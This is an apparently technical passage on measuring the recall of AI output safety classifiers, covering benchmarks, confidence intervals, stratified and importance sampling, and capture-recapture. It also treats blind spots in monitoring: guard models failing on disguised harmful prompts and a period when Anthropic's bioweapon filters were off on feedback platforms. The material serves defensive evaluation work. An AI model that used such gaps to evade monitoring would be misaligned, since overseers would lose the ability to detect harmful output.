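The F1 scores in the table come from Lek and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.5, and the last two columns come from the response set in BELLS-O. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ministral-3b are general models that received a one-line instruction to classify the output as harmful or not.

| Classifier | F1, SafeRLHF | F1, BeaverTails | F1, XSTest-Response | Recall, BELLS-O (95% interval) | False-positive rate, BELLS-O |
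|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ministral-3b | – | – | – | 96.1% (94.7–97.1) | 6.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.7 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 95.8% (94.4–96.9) | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | – | 95.4% (93.9–96.5) | 0.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.4 | 84.1 | 94.7 | 91.3% (89.4–92.9) | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | – | 91.3% (89.4–92.9) | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 87.6 | 69.8 | 89.0 | 82.3% (79.8–84.5) | 2.7% |
| OpenAI moderation service | – | – | – | 69.9% (67.0–72.7) | 0.7% |
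| ShieldGemma 2B | 26.2 | 25.2 | 56.4 | 18.0% (15.7–20.5) | 0.0% |

The BELLS-O figure for Qwen3Guard is for its strict mode. In loose mode its recall would be 88.8%, seven points lower. WildGuard has a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard on two of the public sets and a lower F1 on the third, so a developer could honestly call either model better.

Two papers can name the same test set but run different tests. Lek and colleagues give Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 88.6 on SafeRLHF, while *RealGuard* gives it 44.9. The papers agree almost exactly on its scores for BeaverTails (67.8 and 67.7) and XSTest-Response (90.4 in both), so a fault in running the model is unlikely. The averages in *RealGuard* imply that it used only about 2,000 SafeRLHF responses, but a smaller random sample wouldn't halve the score. The papers probably used different parts of SafeRLHF or counted different responses as unsafe.

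Averages are even harder to compare. *RealGuard* weights each set by its size, which gives Llama Guard 3 an average F1 of 65.1. The unweighted average of the same five scores is 71.7. *GLiGuard* (2026) uses macro-averaged F1, which it describes as the standard protocol, while *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports F1 for the unsafe class only. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calculates its headline average from the better-scoring mode on each set, but a company using the model has to choose one mode and keep it.

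### General models and specialised classifiers

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) was much more critical of specialised classifiers. It used BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O, to test commercial and open safety filters on users' prompts in January and February 2025. The researchers also asked general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 whether each prompt was harmful. The general models did better than the specialised systems, some of which caught none of the plainly worded questions about weapons. The researchers concluded that recognising misuse takes broad ability, so developers should build filters from strong general models.

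That conclusion no longer holds for ordinary content moderation. In BELLS-O, which tested 23 systems on responses, the leading group includes two specialised guard models and three general ones, with recalls between 94.3% and 96.1%. The median specialised system is also about five times as fast as the median general one. The change comes partly from newer guard models and partly from fairer comparisons. In the 2025 test, the researchers scored two of the filters, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, on harmful content as well, although both were built mainly to recognise attacks on a model.

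The scores of general models also depend on the instruction they receive. On the set of requests, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Waibl and colleagues used the shorter instruction for every model to treat them equally, and they note that this understates what Claude can do. A developer choosing a prompted classifier should try several instructions on separate data before comparing it with a guard model.

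Some classifiers give no usable verdict on some responses, and how researchers count these can matter more than the differences in the table. The general model gpt-oss-20b returned a verdict on 1,209 of the 1,300 pairs in BELLS-O, and its recall of 78.8% excludes the other 91. If all 91 were violating and the system let them through, its recall would be about 72%. A developer should count a missing verdict according to what the live system would do with that response.

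### How precise a measured recall is

Suppose a test set contains 200 violating responses and the classifier catches 180. Its measured recall is 90%, but another 200 responses of the same kinds would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Waibl and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works well for proportions near 0% or 100%:

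interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the measured recall, n is the number of violating responses and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 200, the interval is (0.9096 ± 0.0427) / 1.0192, or 85.1% to 93.4%. The classifier may therefore miss between about 7% and 15% of violating responses of this kind.

| Violating responses | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
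|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for recall takes about four times as many violating responses. Adding acceptable responses doesn't narrow the interval, because recall is calculated only from violating ones. Only 78 of the 446 responses in XSTest-Response are violating, so its recall figures are less certain than you might expect from the size of the set.

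Two classifiers may differ in recall even if their intervals overlap. Suppose classifier A catches 180 of the 200 responses and classifier B catches 172. Both were scored on the same responses, so only the responses on which they disagree help to tell them apart. If A caught eight that B missed and B caught none that A missed, chance is an unlikely explanation, because equally good classifiers would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. But if A caught 20 that B missed and B caught 12 that A missed, equally good classifiers would show a gap at least that large about one time in five. McNemar's test makes this comparison. Waibl and colleagues applied it to the five systems with the highest recall on responses and couldn't distinguish the leader from any of the others.

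The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the violating responses are a random sample of the kind the developer cares about and that their labels are correct.

### Recall by category

A classifier with an overall recall of 90% could catch about 90% of violations in every category, or nearly all violations except those in one category. The developer has to calculate recall separately for each category to tell which, and this leaves few examples per category. If the 200 violating responses are spread evenly over ten categories, each has 20. Catching 18 of them gives an interval of 70% to 97%, and even catching all 20 leaves the lower end at 84%.

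If the violating responses in XSTest-Response were split equally among ten categories, each category would have about eight. If a classifier caught seven of the eight, its true recall for that category would probably be between 53% and 98%.

A classifier can also appear weak in a small category by chance. If its true recall is 90% in all ten categories and each contains 20 violating responses, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one category will show a recall of 75% or less. The developer should therefore collect more examples for a category that looks weak before retraining the classifier.

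BELLS-O has 100 violating responses per category, enough to show large differences in recall. The table gives recall for three classifiers, with the average over all 23 systems in the last column. "Integrity and quality" includes plagiarism, academic dishonesty and spam, and "manipulation" includes scams and misinformation.

| Category | Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI moderation | Average of 23 systems |
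|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and quality | 84% | 43% | 40% | 71.5% |
| Manipulation | 90% | 53% | 32% | 77.9% |
| Self-harm | 91% | 89% | 84% | 86.4% |
| Cybercrime | 99% | 90% | 75% | 89.9% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 100% | 95% | 84% | 93.4% |
| Physical harm | 99% | 94% | 93% | 95.3% |

Llama Guard 4 has an overall recall of 82.3% but is weak in two categories. It misses about half of the manipulative responses in this test, which would matter to a bank worried about scams, compared with 6% of the responses involving physical violence.

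Overall recall therefore depends on the mix of categories in the test set. Llama Guard 4's recall averages 48% on two categories, "manipulation" and "integrity and quality", and about 91% on the other eight. Those two make up a fifth of the violating responses, and its overall recall is 82%. If they made up half, its recall would fall to 69%. If the set left them out, it would rise to about 91%.

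### What carries over to live traffic

Recall on a test set is a good guide to recall on live traffic only if the violating responses in both are of the same kinds, in similar proportions and equally hard to recognise. If the developer knows what share of violations in live traffic falls into each category, weighting each category's recall by that share gives a better estimate than the overall figure. But measuring those shares requires finding the violations in live traffic, which the test set was meant to avoid. Average recall also does not measure recall against people trying to evade detection.

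Precision and F1 depend on prevalence, so test-set scores don't carry over to traffic with a different share of violating responses, even when the violating responses themselves match perfectly. The classifier in the earlier example of a million responses a day would have an F1 of 94 on a test set where half the responses are violating, but only 15 on that day's traffic.

The same effect distorts comparisons between test sets. A classifier with 85% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would get an F1 of 88 at the prevalence of BeaverTails and 72 at that of WildGuardTest. A reader who saw only the F1 scores might conclude that the classifier is worse at classifying the responses in WildGuardTest.

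Recalculating precision for a lower prevalence requires an accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless responses, but the 95% interval for its false-positive rate extends to 1.3%. At one violation per thousand responses, its precision could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. Harmless text is easy to obtain, so a developer can narrow this range by running the classifier on tens of thousands of ordinary responses and reviewing the ones it flags.

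### One guard model's fall from 91.0% to 33.8%

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) provides evidence that public benchmarks overstate performance. Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest score on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. The study concerns users' prompts, not models' responses, so it is only indirect evidence about output classifiers.

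Both figures measure accuracy, which counts harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. The new set had 135 harmful prompts and ten harmless ones, so 33.8% accuracy means 49 correct verdicts. Recall on the new prompts was therefore between 29% and 36%, depending on how many of the ten harmless prompts the model got right. Since the model's overall recall was 82.0%, its recall on the public prompts was about 90%, so recall fell about as steeply as accuracy. These calculations rely on the study's count of harmful prompts, but its breakdown by source adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445.

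The fall is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the new prompts is about eight percentage points. Young suggests that the guard models may have seen the public prompts during training, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also harder by design. They put harmful aims into plausible professional settings, while many of the public prompts are openly harmful. One of the new prompts is a question about how a vendor gets access to a company's database, which a guard model could reasonably classify as safe.

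The BELLS-O results make memorised prompts a less likely explanation. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard had 94.9% recall on BELLS-O's 1,100 harmful requests, at most 40% of which came from published collections. Even if every miss were among the new requests, its recall on those would be above 91%. Qwen3Guard can evidently recognise new prompts when they are plainly harmful. Young's study is better evidence that recall can fall sharply on ambiguous text than that Qwen3Guard had memorised the benchmarks.

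Young recommends judging guard models by how little their scores drop on new prompts, but a drop can be small because the model scored poorly to begin with. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Flagging too much also helps a model's score on the new set, where a program that flagged everything would score 93%. The small version of Llama Guard 3 scored highest on the new prompts, at 51.0%, but it also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts across the whole study.

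### Overlap between training and test data

A classifier may have memorised examples from a public test set, which can inflate its measured recall. Suppose 60 of the 200 violating responses in a test set also appear in the training data, and the classifier catches all 60 and 120 of the other 140. Its measured recall is 90%, but its recall on unseen responses is 86%.

Exact copies are easy to remove, but overlap is harder to spot when the training and test responses answer the same requests, or when the same model wrote them and the same people labelled them. WildGuardTest, for instance, has a companion training set that is commonly used for guard models. Lek and colleagues trained on it and on the training part of Aegis 2.0, so they left the test parts of both out of their main comparison. They couldn't rule out similar overlap for the other guard models, because some developers haven't published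 their training data. A developer comparing downloaded models has the same problem, and the only reliable remedy is to write or collect new test examples and keep them private.

Waibl and colleagues have released their test sets to approved users, so others can check the results. But developers may also train future guard models on the released sets, which would make high scores from those models weaker evidence.

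### When the benchmark follows a different policy

A benchmark's labels follow its makers' policy. BeaverTails, for example, sorts harmful responses into 14 categories, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a study of steering models towards safer answers. Evaluations usually reduce such labels to "safe" and "unsafe", as *NExT-Guard* does. Any classifier can then be scored on any set, but a classifier built to a different policy is marked wrong wherever that policy disagrees with the benchmark's.

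Suppose a benchmark labels 200 responses as violating, but 40 of them are essays written for students, which the developer's policy allows. If the classifier doesn't flag those 40 and catches 150 of the other 160, its recall is 75% by the benchmark's labels and 94% by the developer's. A similar difference in policy may partly explain Llama Guard 4's score of 43% on integrity and quality, since a filter built to stop crime and violence would not be expected to flag plagiarism.

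A mismatch is harder to notice when the developer forbids something that the benchmark allows, such as detailed medical dosages. The benchmark then contains no violating examples of that content, so it can't measure the classifier's recall on it. This requires new examples, whereas relabelling the public responses under the developer's own policy is enough when the benchmark forbids something the developer allows.

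### Local language

Policies and vocabulary can both vary within a single language. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested guard models on prompts from Taiwan. Their data came from conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and posts on a popular local forum. They had at least two people label each prompt selected for annotation. They also used a language model to write harmful variants of safe prompts, which they added to the data. The test set had 665 prompts, 20% of them unsafe.

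Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts, a recall of 56% (interval 48% to 65%). About 69% of the misses used a rhetorical question style typical of Taiwanese internet culture. Others contained slang or mixed Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien. A test set translated from English conversations, such as PolyGuardPrompts, would contain few of these expressions, so a classifier could do well on the Chinese portion of that set and still miss much of the unsafe text that people in Taiwan write.

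Chu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 examples from the same data, and its recall rose to 94%. Some of that gain comes from the test set sharing its sources and annotation process with the training data. They acknowledge that they had no second Taiwanese dataset to test on. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, the fine-tuned model's F1 was 0.645, compared with a published 0.538 for the original, so the training doesn't seem to have harmed its performance elsewhere.

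Qwen3Guard, by contrast, wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts in strict mode, 18 of them about politics. One asked the chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. The annotators considered this ordinary civic discussion, although it might count as sensitive in other Mandarin-speaking places. The study covers only prompts, but responses on the same subjects would raise the same disagreement. A developer serving several countries may need a separate test set for each.

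## Estimating recall on live traffic

The violating responses in a test set may differ from those that users receive, so a developer also needs to estimate recall from live traffic. The estimate requires counts of the violating responses that the classifier caught and those it missed. In the earlier example of a million responses a day, the classifier caught 900 violating responses among the 10,890 it flagged and missed 100 among the 989,110 it did not flag.

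In that example, reviewing 500 flags and finding 41 violations gives a 95% interval of about 660 to 1,190 for the number of violations caught that day. If the number of misses were known to be exactly 100, recall would be between 87% and 92%, so most of the uncertainty about recall comes from estimating the misses.

### What a review of flags can measure

Snowflake, a cloud data company, reviewed 610 AI agent sessions that its detector had flagged for cyber misuse. It confirmed 21 detections and judged 561 sessions to be authorised engineering or security work. The other 28 were undecided, with two classed as candidates and 26 needing more context. Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8.0% if all 28 are eventually confirmed.

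These results are compatible with almost any recall. If the detector missed five dangerous sessions, its recall was 81%, and if it missed 500, its recall was 4%. Snowflake warns that the figures do not measure accuracy in production, partly because the detector itself selected the sessions. The review did show that most false alarms came from legitimate work, such as permission checks, that looked like an attack out of context.

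### Labelling unflagged responses at random

The simplest way to estimate the misses is to label a random sample of unflagged responses and scale up the result:

estimated misses = unflagged responses × (misses found / responses labelled)

If reviewers label 10,000 outputs, each miss they find represents about 99 misses in the day's traffic. They will find one miss on average. The table shows the most likely results, assuming the developer knows there were 900 catches.

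| Misses found | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% | 71% to 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 99 | 90% | 62% to 99.7% |
| 2 | 19% | 198 | 82% | 56% to 97% |
| 3 | 6% | 297 | 75% | 51% to 94% |

True recall is 90% in every row. Finding exactly one miss gives almost the right estimate, but the developer can't know that, because the interval runs from 62% to 99.7%. More than a third of the time, reviewers will label 10,000 responses and find no misses, and a developer who reported only the estimate would then be claiming 100% recall.

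Narrowing the interval takes a great many labels. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate how many a random sample needs to estimate a rate to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence:

labels = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of unflagged responses that are violating. The formula gives about 9,500 labels when p is 1% and 96,000 when it is 0.1%. In the example p is about 0.01%, which requires 950,000 labels, nearly all of the day's unflagged responses. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of responses, and correcting for the limited supply reduces the number to about 485,000.

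A developer interested in recall can accept a rougher count of misses. Estimating the number of misses to within 50% would take about 132,000 labels and put recall between 86% and 95%. Reviewers could also label 10,000 responses a day for 30 days. They would find about 30 misses, which would put recall between 86% and 93%. The month-long approach works only if the traffic and the monitored model stay much the same throughout.

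### Stratified sampling

An unflagged response that scored 0.45 is more likely to be violating than one that scored 0.001. Stratified sampling makes use of this by dividing the unflagged responses into groups, called strata, and taking a separate random sample from each. If stratum h contains N_h responses, and reviewers label n_h of them and find m_h misses, then:

estimated misses = sum over strata of N_h × m_h / n_h

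variance = sum over strata of N_h² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

Here p_h is the share of stratum h that is violating, which the developer estimates as m_h / n_h. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the truth. The factor (1 − n_h / N_h) lowers the variance when reviewers label a large part of a stratum. Wei and colleagues square this factor, apparently by mistake, but the change makes little difference when the strata are large.

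Suppose 80 of the 100 misses are among the 20,000 responses just below the threshold, and the remaining 20 are among the other 969,110. The table compares three ways to use 10,000 labels.

| Method | Labels just below the threshold | Labels among the rest | Standard deviation of estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 200 | about 9,800 | 99 |
| Two strata, equal labels | 5,000 | 5,000 | 64 |
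| Two strata, best split | about 2,200 | about 7,800 | 56 |

The improvement comes from labelling more responses near the threshold. If the developer divided the labels among the strata in proportion to their size, the standard deviation would still be about 99.

The best split gives each stratum labels in proportion to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)). Most of the labels go to the low-scoring responses, even though misses are rarest there, because that stratum is so large that it accounts for 94% of the variance under the equal split.

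Poor classifier scores reduce the benefit of stratifying but don't bias the estimate, because people supply the labels and every response has a known chance of selection. The developer can also use a different model to form the strata, which helps when the classifier gives some of its misses very low scores.

Stratified sampling works badly for those low-scoring misses. If reviewers label 5,000 of the 969,110 low-scoring responses, there is a 90% chance that they find none of the 20 misses there. The estimate for the stratum is then zero, but its 95% upper limit is nearly 600 misses, because the limit on the rate is about 3/n when a sample of n contains no cases. With the 80 misses near the threshold, 600 more would put recall at 57%, while the estimate would be 92%. To lower the limit to 50, reviewers would have to label about 58,000 low-scoring responses and find no misses.

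If reviewers find a miss among the 5,000, it counts as 194 misses, and estimated recall drops from 92% to 77%. A developer should expect such jumps from day to day and not assume each one reflects a change in the classifier.

### A proposal for reporting recall under EU law

Wei and colleagues developed their method for the European Union's Digital Services Act. It concerns users' posts and comments on online platforms, not text from AI models. The Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue it should mean precision and recall. Low precision shows that a platform is interfering with lawful speech, while low recall shows that it is leaving harmful content up. The Act also has to respect companies' freedom to do business, so the number of labels matters legally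 as well as financially.

One test of stratified sampling used a ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments, although its accuracy was nearly 95%. A language model then scored the comments that the filter had let through, and the scores were used to group them into strata. The best design needed about half as many labels as a random sample.

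They recommend strata of equal size and a small pilot sample from each to estimate p_h roughly before dividing up the remaining labels. They add one imaginary violating item and one imaginary acceptable item to each pilot, so that a stratum with no violations in its pilot still gets some of the remaining labels. This suits the rates they tested better than the much lower rate in the example, where a pilot of 50 responses from just below the threshold would contain a miss less than one time in five.

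Wei and colleagues also estimated what share of personal attacks the moderators of six Reddit communities removed. They labelled 400 visible comments from each community. Estimated recall ranged from 9.9% in r/politics to 83.6% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because the records of removed comments were incomplete and they counted every removed comment as a personal attack. The limit for r/legaladvice is not very informative, since its moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If only a tenth of the removed comments there were personal attacks, recall would be 34%.

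The published intervals also look too narrow. The one for r/politics runs from 9.2% to 10.7%, but it is based on about 28 attacks found among 400 comments. The paper's own figures for the number of labels required imply an interval of roughly 8% to 13%.

Even if regulators adopted the proposal, it might not cover classifiers that read a chatbot's responses. Anthropic reports under the Act on some features of Claude.ai, but notes that its models' built-in protections, including prompt classifiers, apply to parts of the service outside the Act's scope.

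### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each response its own chance of selection, usually a higher one for a higher score, and corrects for this afterwards. Let n be the number of draws and q_i the probability that any one draw picks response i. Then:

estimated misses = sum, over the violating responses drawn, of 1 / (n × q_i)

A response that is ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much, so the estimate is right on average. Suppose the 20,000 responses just below the threshold all score 0.3, the rest all score 0.01, and the developer makes 10,000 draws with probabilities proportional to the scores.

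| Score | Unflagged responses | Expected draws | Each miss found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20,000 | 3,824 | 5.2 misses |
| 0.01 | 969,110 | 6,176 | 157 misses |

The standard deviation of the estimated misses is about 60, a little lower than with two strata and equal labels. But the method depends on the classifier not being too confident about its misses. If one miss had a score of 0.001 and a draw picked it, that response would count as about 1,570 misses. Most samples would not include it and would give estimates that were slightly too low, while the occasional sample that did would give one that was far too high.

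A remedy is to add a small constant to every score before drawing the sample. With a constant of 0.01, the same response would count as about 233 misses instead of 1,570. Each miss just below the threshold would count as 8.3 instead of 5.2, because the constant shifts some draws to low-scoring responses.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that has run every day at Pinterest for over a year. It measures what share of views went to user content that broke a given policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its weight:

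w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

Here C is the number of views that day, s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and ε is the small constant that keeps low-scoring items in the sample. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. A chatbot's response usually has one reader, so C would be 1 for an output classifier, and the weight would reduce to the score plus a constant.

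The system can draw its sample without holding the whole day's content in memory. For each item, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(U) / w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the m items with the lowest values, where m is the number of labels the labeling budget allows. Items with high weights tend to get low values, but any item can be selected.

Unequal weights can make an estimate less precise, so Pinterest tracks the effective sample size:

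effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights in this formula are the ones the estimate applies to the sampled items, not the items' chances of selection. In the importance-sampling example above, 10,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 6,400. They still give a better estimate of the misses than a simple random sample of 10,000 does, because they include about 15 misses instead of one. For rare violations, Dobi and colleagues treat the number of violations found as the main constraint and use the effective sample size as a check.

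The same daily sample can show prevalence by country or by the age of the content, if the system stores how many views of each sampled item belong to each group. A developer could similarly use one sample to estimate misses by language or type of harm, though each group would contain few misses.

A language model does most of the labelling, which has cut costs to less than a tenth of those of human review and made larger samples affordable. When violations are very rare, however, a labeller's false alarms can outnumber the real violations.

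Pinterest's figure is a prevalence, so to convert it into recall, a developer also needs the number of violations the system stopped. Pinterest keeps its prevalence levels confidential, so outsiders can't tell how precise the estimates are for the rarest harms. Dobi and colleagues report that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is good evidence that user reports can't replace sampling.

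### Combining strata and weights

A developer can also divide the responses into strata and use importance sampling within each one. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested this combination at Amazon on six classification tasks and compared methods by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. The table shows the error of simple random sampling divided by the error of each method, so a figure below 1 means the method did worse than simple random sampling.

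| Task | Labels | Importance sampling alone | With strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Handwritten digits (Digits data) | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |

Strata helped where the scores predicted the errors poorly, as in breast cancer diagnosis, but reduced the benefit on the Digits data. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro warn that scores that match the errors very badly can eliminate the benefit.

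Their method estimates the overall error rate, not recall, and the lowest error rate in their tests was 0.44%, over 40 times the rate of misses in the example. They also give each stratum labels in proportion to its size, because nobody knows the best split before labelling starts. If the strata were based on score, the 20,000 responses just below the threshold would get only about 200 labels. A developer looking for rare misses would probably do better to form the strata by topic or language and use the scores only for the weights.

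*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes a method for violations as rare as one in a million that changes the selection probabilities as labels come in. The method requires labelling in rounds, which is difficult if reviewers return all their labels in one batch.

### Capture-recapture with two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch has marks. A developer can treat two detectors as the two catches. If the classifier finds A violating responses, a second detector finds B, and both find the same C responses, then:

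estimated total violations = A × B / C

estimated recall of the classifier = C / B

Suppose reviewers read everything a second detector flagged and confirm 500 violations, 450 of which the classifier also flagged. The classifier's estimated recall is then 90%. If it caught 900 violations in total, the estimated number of violations is 900 / 0.9 = 1,000. The 95% interval for recall is 87% to 92%, much narrower than the interval from 10,000 random labels. Reviewers have to confirm the second detector's flags because otherwise its false alarms would count as misses when the classifier correctly left them unflagged.

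This calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that the classifier is equally likely to catch a violation whether or not the second detector does. Two safety classifiers are unlikely to be independent, since both catch plainly worded violations more easily. Suppose the day's traffic actually contained 1,500 violations, 1,000 of them plain and 500 unusual.

| | Plain (1,000) | Unusual (500) | All (1,500) |
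|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier catches | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Second detector catches | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Both catch | 408 | 2 | 410 |

The estimated recall is 410 / 500, or 82%, but the true figure is 900 / 1,500, or 60%. The interval around 82% would be narrow and exclude 60%, because it allows only for chance, not for the failed assumption. Calculating each column separately gives the right totals here, but a developer would first have to know which violations are unusual. The total for the unusual ones would also depend on only two shared catches.

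The estimate of recall can also be too low, which happens when the detectors specialise in different harms and so catch few of the same violations. A second detector that works differently from the classifier may therefore not be independent of it. User reports or a keyword search could serve as the second detector, but they also find some kinds of violation more easily than others.

The estimate is still useful as a warning. If a second detector finds many violations that the classifier missed, those misses are real even if the detectors aren't independent. High overlap is weaker evidence of good recall because both detectors may miss the same violations, as with relative recall.

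### Traffic that the classifier never reads

All these estimates start from a list of responses, and a list of the responses that the classifier scored leaves out any that never reached it. Users can receive violating responses from that traffic too, so the developer needs an end-to-end figure:

end-to-end recall = share of violating responses that the classifier reads × recall on those responses

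Coverage is the share of all traffic that the classifier reads. If coverage is 80% and recall on the scanned traffic is 90%, end-to-end recall is 72% when violations are equally common in scanned and unscanned traffic. It falls to 51% when violations are three times as common in the unscanned traffic.

The developer should therefore sample from records of every response the model sent and treat unscanned responses as another stratum. Suppose 50,000 responses bypass the classifier in one day, and reviewers find four violations in a sample of 2,000. That adds an estimated 100 misses. If the classifier caught 900 violations and missed 100 in the scanned traffic, including the unscanned misses lowers estimated recall from 90% to 82%.

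Failures inside the system can create smaller gaps. Snowflake's detector records dropped inputs and unreadable model outputs as errors, not as harmless sessions. Pinterest gives items without a risk score the day's median score, so it can still sample them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a much larger gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological-weapons safeguards did not cover its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags.

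End-to-end recall on that traffic was zero, regardless of the classifiers' recall elsewhere. The missing records made the gap hard to notice because there were no flags to review. A developer can catch this kind of failure by comparing the number of responses the model sends with the number the classifier scores for each route to the model. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, in February.

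Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent on the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other red-teaming, according to both The Next Web and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

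This is reassuring about the flagged transcripts, but it doesn't measure what Sonnet 5 missed. The check also covered only what people wrote, so it could have overlooked a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. A random sample would not have shown precisely how many violations there were either. If reviewers had labelled 10,000 of the 133 million exchanges and found no violations, there could still have been about 40,000 in the full set. At that scale, rescanning everything with a capable model was probably the best option, and a stratified sample of the transcripts it didn't flag would have roughly estimated its recall.

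Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the main worry. If someone claimed to have evaded the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that their traffic had never passed through them.

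## Measuring recall when the reference labels are imperfect

Estimating recall on live traffic can take hundreds of thousands of labels, far more than people can supply, so developers often use a language model to label the data. The recall figure then depends on that model's mistakes as well as the classifier's. Anthropic's self-assessment, announced in October 2026, is a good example because its main results come from a comparison with another classifier.

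### How Claude assesses its own conversations

In self-assessment, Claude judges each conversation right after it replies. This takes little extra computing because of the key-value (KV) cache, where a language model stores its calculations for each token so that it doesn't have to repeat them for later ones. By the end of a reply, the cache already covers the whole conversation, so Claude only has to process a short instruction and write the assessment. A separate classifier would have to read the conversation from the beginning, usually along with a long policy. The Bengali newspaper Prothom Alo, in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, reports that an assessment takes about ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% to computing, compared with about 24% for one of Anthropic's earlier safeguards.

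Anthropic trained Claude to write these assessments by having it reproduce examples from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had read all the safety rules, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). A second stage of training rewarded Claude for six things, including detecting violations, naming the right category and giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

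Zhang and colleagues report that, for Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of a stronger prompted classifier's flags. That figure includes the high-priority flags, of which it caught 94%, so it caught a smaller share of the rest. If a fifth of the flags were high-priority, that share would be about 74%.

Business Today correctly describes the 78% as a share of another classifier's flags. This makes it relative recall, which can be much higher or lower than true recall. 凤凰网 and Prothom Alo instead present it as the share of harmful conversations that the system catches, which would be true recall.

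### When the reference misses violations

Call the stronger classifier the reference. Suppose 1,000 conversations break the policy and the reference catches 700 of them. The tested classifier catches 78% of those 700, or 546, but only 30% of the 300 that the reference missed, or 90. Its relative recall is 78%, but its true recall is 636 out of 1,000, or about 64%. In general:

true recall = R × a + (1 − R) × b

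Here R is the reference's recall, a is the tested classifier's relative recall, and b is the share of the reference's misses that the tested classifier catches. Comparing the two classifiers gives only a. With R at 70% and a at 78%, true recall depends on b as follows.

| Share of the reference's misses that the classifier catches (b) | True recall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 54.6% |
| 30% | 63.6% |
| 78% | 78.0% |
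| 100% | 84.6% |

Relative recall equals true recall only if the classifier catches violations that the reference missed at the same rate as those the reference found. It usually catches the missed ones at a lower rate, so relative recall is too high, as is also usual with capture-recapture estimates of recall.

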